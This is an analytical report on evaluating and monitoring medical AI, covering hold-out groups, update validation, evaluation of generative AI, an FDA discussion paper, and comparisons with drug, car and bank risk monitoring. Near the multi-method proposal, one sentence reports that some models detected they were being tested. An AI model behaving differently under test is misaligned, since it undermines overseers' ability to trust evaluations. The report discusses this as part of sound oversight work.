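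For example, suppose 20% of treated patients of a certain kind deteriorate, compared with 40% of untreated ones. Before the tool was deployed, doctors treated a quarter of such patients, so their risk under ordinary care is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40%, or 35%. If nearly all of them now receive treatment, naive retraining would have given a figure close to 20%.

The correction works only if the hospital has recorded everything through which the tool affects outcomes, and if some patients of each kind still go untreated. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, doubt that most UK health services can meet the first condition. Surgeons may look at a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery, but nobody records how much it influenced the decision to operate.

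### Hold-out groups

Chislett and colleagues instead favour a hold-out group of patients whose doctors do not see the model's score. These patients can receive all the usual treatments, and developers retrain the model on their records alone. There are three ways to choose them:

| Selection | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients | They represent the whole population | They have not consented |
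| Random hospitals or districts | Everyone at one site gets the same standard of care | The sites may be untypical, and care depends on where patients live |
| Volunteers | They have consented | They are rarely typical, so the new model may be less accurate for others |

The ethical objection to a hold-out group is that doctors should use any information that helps the patient in front of them. A randomly selected hold-out group deprives some patients of that information, without asking them, for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues reply that a model nobody can safely update will eventually fail everyone, including the patients the objection is meant to protect. They add that doctors withhold only a score, and that random selection spreads the burden fairly. They accept that a hold-out group may be unjustifiable, even with consent, if patients in it could come to harm.

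The reply is more convincing for slow risks than for emergencies. A doctor who does not see a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease this year can usually act later, but a patient whose sepsis alert stays hidden may have only hours. The number of patients harmed can also be large. If developers need 500 cases of deterioration and 10% of patients deteriorate, the group must contain 5,000 patients. In the earlier example the tool prevented up to 40 deteriorations per 1,000 patients, so a group of that size could have as many as 200 deteriorations that the tool would have prevented.

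The reply also compares hold-out groups with unsafe retraining, but a hospital can instead keep the old model as long as it stays within its limits. For an emergency alarm, a staggered launch is a better source of data than a hold-out group, because wards still waiting for the tool can serve as the comparison and no one has to withdraw a warning system already in use.

### Comparing two versions on the same patients

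Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, was updated under a plan. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 also uses age, sex and a measure of lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when these are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

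| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required the researchers to rule out a ten-point fall, and version 2 passed easily. It is still uncertain whether version 2 is better, because the versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them, which could easily be chance.

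The test has other weaknesses. Ten points is a generous margin for a tool that found only 41% of cases. The researchers, who include the product's developers, reused the patients from their test of version 1. This makes the comparison fair, but the records date from 2005 to 2018, so the study provides little evidence of performance on current scanners. Each reuse of a test set also gives developers another chance to tailor a model to it, and the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

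An update can improve a system's average performance and still introduce new errors. Suppose a new version of a head-scan system finds 60 bleeds that the old version missed, but misses 40 that the old version found. It has improved overall, but radiologists who know the old version's weaknesses will not expect the 40 new misses. Software engineers look for such errors with regression tests, which rerun a fixed set of cases that earlier versions handled correctly. For the head-scan system, the set should include every scan that has exposed a fault in the past.

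### Version records, rollback and the hospital's position

Staff can trace an error to an update only if the hospital stores the software version and threshold with every result. They should mark each release on their monitoring charts and avoid installing an update in the same week as a new scanner.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. Brown and Szewczyk list rollback criteria as part of a plan's protocol. The hospital has to restore the old threshold too, because the same score can mean different things in different versions. If the manufacturer released the update because the old version failed on a new scanner, rollback would bring that fault back, so the hospital should suspend the tool instead.

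Hospitals have little say over updates unless their contracts provide for it. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users can opt out of an update or read the new labelling before it, but gives users no right to either. It also asks whether manufacturers will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version. This matters for patients whom doctors follow over time, because an update may raise a patient's score even if the disease has not changed.

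A purchase contract can therefore require advance notice, test results by subgroup and scanner, and time to test the update locally, as well as the access to old versions that investigators need. These terms are even more useful for general-purpose language models, which suppliers may change without notice.

The local test does not have to be expensive. The hospital can run the new version silently beside the old one on its next 2,780 head scans, the number in its original study. If the versions disagree on 3% of them, experts need to read only about 83 scans to learn which version makes fewer mistakes, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. The hospital can keep using the old version until the results are in, after checking that the supplier will still provide security fixes for it.

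## Generative AI in clinical use

Every tool described so far produces a score or a flag that staff can compare with a verified answer, but generative AI produces free text. Suppose the hospital also has a language model that drafts discharge summaries, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital and what should happen next. Two good doctors would summarise the same stay differently, so there is no single correct text to score a draft against. The seven lifecycle steps still apply, but four features of generative systems make some steps much harder.

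| Feature | Steps affected | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single right answer | Limits, evaluation | Every sentence is true, but the draft omits a penicillin allergy | Set a separate limit for each type of error |
| Different answers to the same prompt | Evaluation, regression tests | The allergy is missing from one draft in 20 | Run each test case many times |
| Open-ended use | Harm analysis | A doctor asks the summary tool for a drug dose | Block other uses, or test the likely ones |
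| A model that its supplier may change | Baseline, monitoring, updates | Drafts become longer overnight | Require notice of changes, and rerun tests on a schedule |

The limit for omitted allergies might be one per 1,000 summaries. To be 95% confident that the rate is below this limit, experts would have to read about 3,000 summaries without finding an omitted allergy. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours.

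Testing the summary tool takes more work because its drafts vary between runs. If the model omits a particular patient's allergy from one draft in 20, a single test has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and a set of ten drafts has a 60% chance. The hospital would need 59 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. Rerunning each old failure once is a reasonable regression test for the head-scan tool, but for the summary tool it would miss many remaining faults.

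### Use in US hospitals

Most US hospitals use generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 77% used it in 2025, based on 2,203 hospitals' responses to an American Hospital Association survey. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported 31.5% for 2024, but counted only tools built into the hospital's record system. By that measure, use roughly doubled to 61% in 2025.

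| Use of generative AI, 2025 | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recordings of consultations | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Drafting discharge summaries | 34% |
| Summarising records for nursing handovers | 33% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |
| Requesting insurers' prior authorisation | 30% |
| Summarising records for a transfer of care | 26% |

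These figures don't show how many patients or staff the tools reach, because a hospital with a small pilot may count the same as one that uses a tool everywhere.

Among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had models from third parties, 61% had models from the vendor of their record system, and 29% had self-developed models. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" usually means a commercial model that the hospital has modified, for example by adding its own prompts. A hospital that does this has changed the system its supplier tested, so it needs to do its own evaluation.

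Everson and colleagues studied whether hospitals using predictive models checked most of them for accuracy, for bias and after launch. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did only one of these checks already used generative AI, compared with 40% of those that did all three and 28% of those that did none. The hospitals in the last group that used generative AI had little practice in local evaluation before adopting systems that are harder to evaluate.

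### Benchmarks, grading models and expert review

The easiest test to run is a benchmark of closed questions, such as MedQA, which uses medical exam questions with fixed answers. A developer can test a model on thousands of these questions after every change. But the questions may have appeared in the model's training data, and choosing from a list of answers is easier than diagnosing a patient who has described only some of their symptoms.

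Developers increasingly use a second language model to grade free text. They give it a written scoring guide, called a rubric, with criteria such as whether a summary includes every allergy in the record and whether the notes support each diagnosis. Grading models can score far more text than doctors can, but they tend to give higher scores to long answers and to answers from models like themselves. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer a grader from a different model family.

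Expert review is the most realistic of these methods and the most expensive. Clinicians score ordinary answers and also try to provoke dangerous ones, for instance by pleading with the model or pretending to be a doctor. Their scores are an imperfect standard because two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more, according to Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues.

### Checking a grading model against experts

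To check whether a grading model is good enough, the hospital can have at least two clinicians independently label the same answers without seeing the model's grades, and have a third settle disagreements. The answers should exclude any the team used to write the rubric.

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Grading model: unsafe | 30 | 19 |
| Grading model: safe | 20 | 931 |

The grading model agrees with the experts on 96.1% of the summaries, but a model that passed everything would agree on 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

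kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, chance alone would produce 90.6% agreement, so kappa is about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The hospital can compare this with the kappa between two of its clinicians, since a grading model can hardly be expected to agree with experts more than they agree with each other. Kappa doesn't show which mistakes the grader makes. The grader here misses 20 of the 50 unsafe summaries, so its sensitivity is 60% (95% confidence interval about 46% to 74%). To narrow that range, the clinicians would need to label more unsafe summaries, which they could look for deliberately.

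The hospital can also correct the grader's results for its known errors:

true unsafe rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the grading model later flags 7.8% of summaries, up from 4.9%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, the formula gives a true unsafe rate of 10%, up from 5%. Without the correction, the rise would appear to be 2.9 percentage points instead of 5. The formula is valid only if the grader's error rates have not changed, so clinicians have to label a new sample whenever the supplier changes either model, and at regular intervals in between.

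### The multi-method proposal

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, all but two of whom work for Google, propose combining the three methods throughout a system's life. A team first describes who will use the system, what they want and what steps they will take. For a member of the public checking symptoms, the main danger is an answer that omits a warning sign, while for a doctor summarising notes it is an invented or missing fact. The team then tests accuracy, safety and usefulness separately, because an answer can be accurate but dangerous, or safe but too complicated to follow.

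Closed benchmarks identify areas that need closer examination, grading models assess a wide range of cases, and experts examine the difficult ones. The team repeats this process for the underlying model, for the finished product and after launch. The team sets pass marks according to the risk of each use, and the proposal specifies none that apply to all uses.

After launch, the developer watches for drift and instability while the hospital checks safety in its own workflow. This covers two of NIST's monitoring categories, functionality and human factors. Complaints alone are unlikely to reveal enough, because users change what they ask as they get used to a system. The team turns new failures into test cases for the next version.

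One suggestion is to have automated checks clear low-risk answers and send doubtful ones to clinicians. Clinicians would then never see a dangerous answer that the checks had wrongly cleared, so experts should also read a random sample of the cleared answers, as with the unflagged head scans. The proposal is a framework and includes no trial showing that systems which pass it cause less harm.

Monitoring is also necessary because some models have detected that they were being tested, as Rao and colleagues note, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

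### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model can also do well when tested on its own and still fail to help the person using it. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing a person with symptoms. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

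| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The transcripts show that users left out important symptoms and often did not adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in similar words and received opposite advice.

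The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results predicted people's results poorly. The multi-method proposal may have the same problem, since its grading models assess conversations with simulated users who hold back details at first. A developer can use such conversations to find faults, but needs real users to measure how much a chatbot helps.

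The participants were not ill, and someone in pain might give a fuller or more confused account. The three models are also old for late 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. The gap may therefore be larger or smaller with real patients or newer models, but a developer can find out only by testing people and the model together.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Results were better when the users were clinicians and the software read their notes automatically. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious error. The clinician makes the final decision.

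In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where they randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an assistant called AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and found that the group with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms.

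Both the model and the way Penda introduced the tool mattered. At first, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached them and tracked how they responded, and the share of visits that ended with a red warning fell. A hospital that bought the same software without this support might get a smaller benefit.

The reviewers judged the visits from the clinicians' notes. If the assistant prompted clinicians to write down things they were already doing, some of the improvement would reflect better records rather than better care. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study team included Penda and OpenAI staff, who had an interest in a good result. PATH, a global health nonprofit, has since worked with Penda on a randomised trial designed to measure patients' outcomes directly.

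The Kenyan and British studies differ in their users, tasks and software, so they cannot show which difference explains the results. AI Consult plausibly avoided the main problem in the British study because a trained clinician had already collected the relevant facts.

### The FDA's two axes

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The agency says the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. Regulators have little experience with these devices. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but the consultancy Innolitics points to UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025 that has a narrow, clinician-supervised language-model function.

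The FDA would place each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and the second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. A heart disease risk score is at the lowest level. The examples below come from Crowell & Moring and from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

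| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs an action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Takes an action | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

A manufacturer could not lower a device's position by adding "talk to your doctor" to its advice. The FDA would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chatbot that begins with general information may end by telling a patient what to do. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a harm, as would sending too few. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that unnecessary referrals can cause anxiety, use up resources and erode trust.

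Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the two axes do not determine whether a product is a device, how much evidence each position on them would require, or how the positions relate to Classes I to III. The first gap could matter most to hospitals, because their most common use of generative AI, drafting notes from consultations, may fall outside device law.

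### Evidence before and after sale

The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with exams followed by supervised practice. The exams would be benchmarks covering ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. A device could fail by refusing too many reasonable requests. The manufacturer would test the finished product, including its prompts and safeguards, not just the underlying model.

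The manufacturer could put the device through the equivalent of supervised practice by testing it on past cases, running it silently, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or running a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. Where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. A language model could judge the answers if it were independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model.

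In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) objects that the FDA has not explained how manufacturers should set the requirements that determine their pass marks. A manufacturer that chooses its benchmarks before deciding which errors are tolerable cannot tell whether a score of 90% is good enough.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for better monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers would repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Change control plans could cover some updates, but others would come from the supplier of the underlying model, so the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect them. Suppliers could also give the agency confidential information about their models in a voluntary file, but Innolitics notes that the FDA recognises suppliers have little incentive to do so.

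Innolitics, which sells services to manufacturers, strongly supports this trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The argument holds for rare errors. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 100 dangerous answers a month in a service with 100,000 monthly conversations. But monitoring finds those errors only after patients have received the answers, and only if someone looks for them.

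The trade would therefore be reasonable for a tool whose errors users can easily notice and correct, and much less so for one that acts alone in an emergency. It would also need enforcement, but the FDA does not generally require monitoring plans for 510(k) devices, and Lenz thinks some of the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to accept such trades for other devices, even though its guidance allows them.

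### Where the comments disagree

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about how much the two axes should decide. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the axes to plan evidence and monitoring but opposes making them a new classification system, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It fears that a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a product could lead to very different requirements, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

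The FDA is considering whether to treat patient-facing tools as riskier because patients often cannot recognise a wrong answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that the risk depends on what happens between the answer and the treatment. A tool that helps a patient prepare questions for an appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose today. That distinction is sensible, but the British study gives the FDA a good reason to require tests with real patients for both kinds of tool.

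The Chamber also rejects the comparison with doctors' exams, because "competency" suggests a general ability that a device may not have. It would rather test devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The practical difference may be small, since the FDA would also choose benchmarks to fit the intended use. Reporting results for each task would at least make it harder to advertise a good overall score that hides a dangerous weakness.

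Commenters also disagree about whether the FDA needs new rules, a dispute that predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, considered the FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. This is persuasive for faults in the model, which a doctor cannot inspect, but less so when a hospital has written its own prompts or given the tool to staff it was not meant for. "Developer" can also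 mean two companies, the manufacturer of the device and the supplier of the underlying model. The FDA would hold the manufacturer responsible for the finished device, even if the supplier changed the model and the manufacturer had no way to find out.

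## How drugs, cars and banking monitor risk

Medicines, automated cars and the models that banks use to judge loans also carry risks that testing before release cannot fully reveal. Each industry monitors those risks differently, and some of its methods would work for medical AI.

| | Drugs | Automated cars (US) | Bank models (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before release | Trials in up to a few thousand patients | No federal test of driving ability | Validation, generally before first use |
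| Counts after release | Suspected reactions, and illnesses in insurance and hospital records | Crashes | Gaps between forecasts and outcomes |
| Who counts | Companies, regulators and researchers | Companies, which report to the regulator | The bank |
| What forces action | Regulators can order studies, new warnings or withdrawal | Defect investigations and recalls | The bank's own limits, and supervisors if its practices are unsafe |

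### Drugs

A company usually tests a new drug in three phases. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a few hundred to about 3,000 patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 of them could have a reaction that no trial revealed.

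Since 2007, the FDA has been able to order further studies of a drug after approving it. Regulators also collect spontaneous reports, in which doctors, patients and companies describe a reaction they suspect a drug caused. Analysts cannot calculate a risk from these reports, just as they cannot from voluntary reports of AI failures, so they check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, call this the most common study design for finding suspected reactions in such reports.

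Here is the calculation for an invented drug:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | A = 20 | B = 980 |
| All other drugs | C = 2,500 | D = 497,500 |

reporting odds ratio = (A / B) / (C / D) = (20 / 980) / (2,500 / 497,500) = 4.1

*Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives the formula for the 95% confidence interval:

e^(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D))

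The interval here runs from 2.6 to 6.3. The European Medicines Agency recommends treating a result as a possible signal if there are at least five reports and the lower limit is above 1, according to *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen’s Neuropsychiatric Safety*. *Assessment of safety profile of secukinumab in real-world scenario*, which used the FDA's reports, also required the ratio itself to be above 2. The invented drug meets both standards, so experts would read the 20 reports and look for other explanations.

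The result does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. Suppose a news story about a harmless rash prompts 3,000 extra reports for the new drug. B rises to 3,980, the ratio falls to 1.0 and the signal disappears, although the drug is as dangerous as before. A news story about liver failure could create a false signal in the same way.

Signals also depend on which drugs are compared. A safe drug for people with liver disease will still attract reports of liver failure. *Metabolic Disturbances Associated with Beta-Blocker Therapy* reduced this problem by comparing each beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, only with other beta-blockers. The paper could not remove duplicate reports from the public European data, and with a threshold of five reports, a single duplicate can create a signal.

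Fusaroli and colleagues warn that a surge of published analyses has caused unjustified alarm and obscured true signals. They present a reporting guideline, READUS-PV, as a remedy. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* supports the guideline but notes that nobody has yet shown it reduces false positives.

To measure the risk itself, researchers use insurance claims and hospital records, as the FDA does through a network called Sentinel. Suppose 100,000 people start a new drug and 30 go into hospital with liver failure within a year, compared with 12 of 100,000 similar people on an older drug. The risk is 2.5 times as high with the new drug. Doctors may have given the new drug to sicker patients, and researchers can correct for this only if the records show the difference. But researchers know who took each drug and when, because pharmacies record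 every prescription to get paid.

There is no equivalent record of who was exposed to medical AI. An insurance claim for a head scan seldom shows whether an algorithm analysed the scan, and a patient's notes seldom show which version ran or what the doctor saw. Researchers therefore cannot search national records to find out whether patients did worse after a hospital started using a particular tool. There are also too few reports to use disproportionality analysis instead. Ren and colleagues found no reports for most of the AI devices they searched for.

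A hospital that already stores the software version and threshold with every result could start by copying them into the patient's record. It would also have to decide whether a patient counts as exposed when the tool analyses the scan, when a radiologist sees the result, or when the result changes the treatment. The first definition is the easiest to apply and the hardest for staff to bias, because it does not depend on their memory.

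### Automated cars

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no federal standard includes a test of how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, plans to ask the public how to assess such driving, according to a listing by the Office of Management and Budget, which coordinates federal regulation. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing rules for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

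Since 2021, NHTSA has instead relied heavily on crash reports. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. It was issued in April 2025, took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies for three years from the date of issue. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or driver assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Companies must report more about automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, than about driver assistance systems, which a human must supervise constantly.

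| Crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | No report | 5 days |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |

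The deadline starts when the company hears of the crash, even from a news story it has not verified. A company that fails to report may have to pay up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that its staff often did not follow up for several days, so the one-day deadline added work without much benefit.

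A company may report more crashes only because it has better data. If a car transmits data after a crash, its manufacturer learns of the crash at once, while another manufacturer may learn of one only if the owner complains. Companies also do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage voluntarily, and most comparisons with human drivers therefore concern Waymo.

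The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and divides crashes into 11 types. According to a summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

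An independent study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), *Rise of the machines*, came to a similar conclusion. The three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, and have submitted the paper to a journal. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report even tiny bumps, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. Kusano and colleagues had partly dealt with this by adding estimated unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of each automated-vehicle crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

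IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) started with 1,692 incident reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and 736 remained after excluding those that were not real crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation. The study classed 22% of these as serious enough to report, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

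The judgements are subjective, but the result does not depend on a few of them. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the study, so 64 crashes is about 1.3 per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers. At the human rate, the count would have been about 200. Teoh and colleagues still consider their method unsustainable, because people cannot keep reading every description as fleets grow.

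Without mileage data, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. The IIHS figures show how that mix could mislead someone who treated it as a measure of risk. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. But because Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, these collisions made up nearly twice as large a share of its crashes. An analyst who had only the crash reports might conclude that driverless cars attract rear-end collisions. Disproportionality analysis of drug reports has the same weakness.

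Crash counts also miss some harms, such as a death caused by a delayed ambulance when there was no collision. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told companies to present solutions for driverless cars that entered emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. Single events have sometimes had more effect than crash rates. According to Teoh and colleagues, two notorious crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to shut down automated-driving programmes.

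### Why a death rate takes 275 million miles

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports, but this is weak evidence of safety. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 58% chance of covering 50 million miles without a death.

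Kalra and Paddock asked how far cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the human one. If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−r × m). The required distance is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A death during the test would increase the distance required.

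| Deaths | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

A fleet of automated cars as safe as human drivers would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate its death rate to within 20%. No company can drive that far before release, so the death rate has to be measured while the public is exposed to the risk.

Waymo had almost covered the first of these distances by September 2026, when it reported 271 million driverless miles (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). It had said in June that its cars were covering more than 4 million miles a week, so it has probably passed 275 million since. That mileage answers the question only if nobody died and the human rate is a fair comparison. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.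 The total also probably combines several versions of the software, because 275 million miles takes about 16 months at 4 million a week.

Injury crashes are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure them. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 50 million miles were enough to show the difference. This is good evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still fail badly in a rare situation. Companies can test rare situations in simulations and on test tracks, but only the ones someone has thought of.

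### Banking

Banks use models to predict which borrowers will default, to detect money laundering and to estimate their losses in a recession. From 2011, US supervisors' main guidance on these models was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026, so checklists based on SR 11-7 are out of date. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also rescinded older texts on credit scoring and money-laundering models.

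The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes three main kinds of check:

1. Independent validation. Experts examine the model's design, data and assumptions, generally before its first use. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. If the bank has to use a model before validation is complete, it should limit its use or watch it more closely.
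2. Ongoing monitoring. Staff check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change, and follow agreed procedures when it does not.
3. Outcomes analysis. The bank compares forecasts with what happened, and considers adjusting or rebuilding the model if the gap stays outside its limits.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default, and 260 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, the number would rarely exceed about 230 by chance. But when a large employer closes, many of its workers may default together, so the bank has to find out whether the extra defaults came from errors in the model or from the local economy. The bank also cannot see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, when hospital staff treat a patient because of an alert, the hospital cannot see what would have happened without the treatment.

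A bank that buys a model has the same responsibilities, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance recommends that the bank validate the model, or have someone else do so, and compare the model's results with actual outcomes. Banks also commonly keep an inventory of their models, which helps them notice when several rely on the same data or assumption and could fail together.

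These are recommendations, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The more that depends on a model, the more effort a bank should put into managing it.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly, but it covers other AI models. A bank with a generative AI chatbot for customer service has to rely on its general risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on generative and agentic AI. Hospitals therefore have no banking standard to copy yet for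 tools that write discharge summaries.

### What carries over to medical AI

| | Drugs | Automated cars | Bank models | Medical AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Prescriptions | Miles, if the company publishes them | Every loan and score | Scattered logs |
| Outcome | Illness that may have another cause | Crash, usually obvious at once | Missed payment with a date and amount | Diagnosis that may come late or never |
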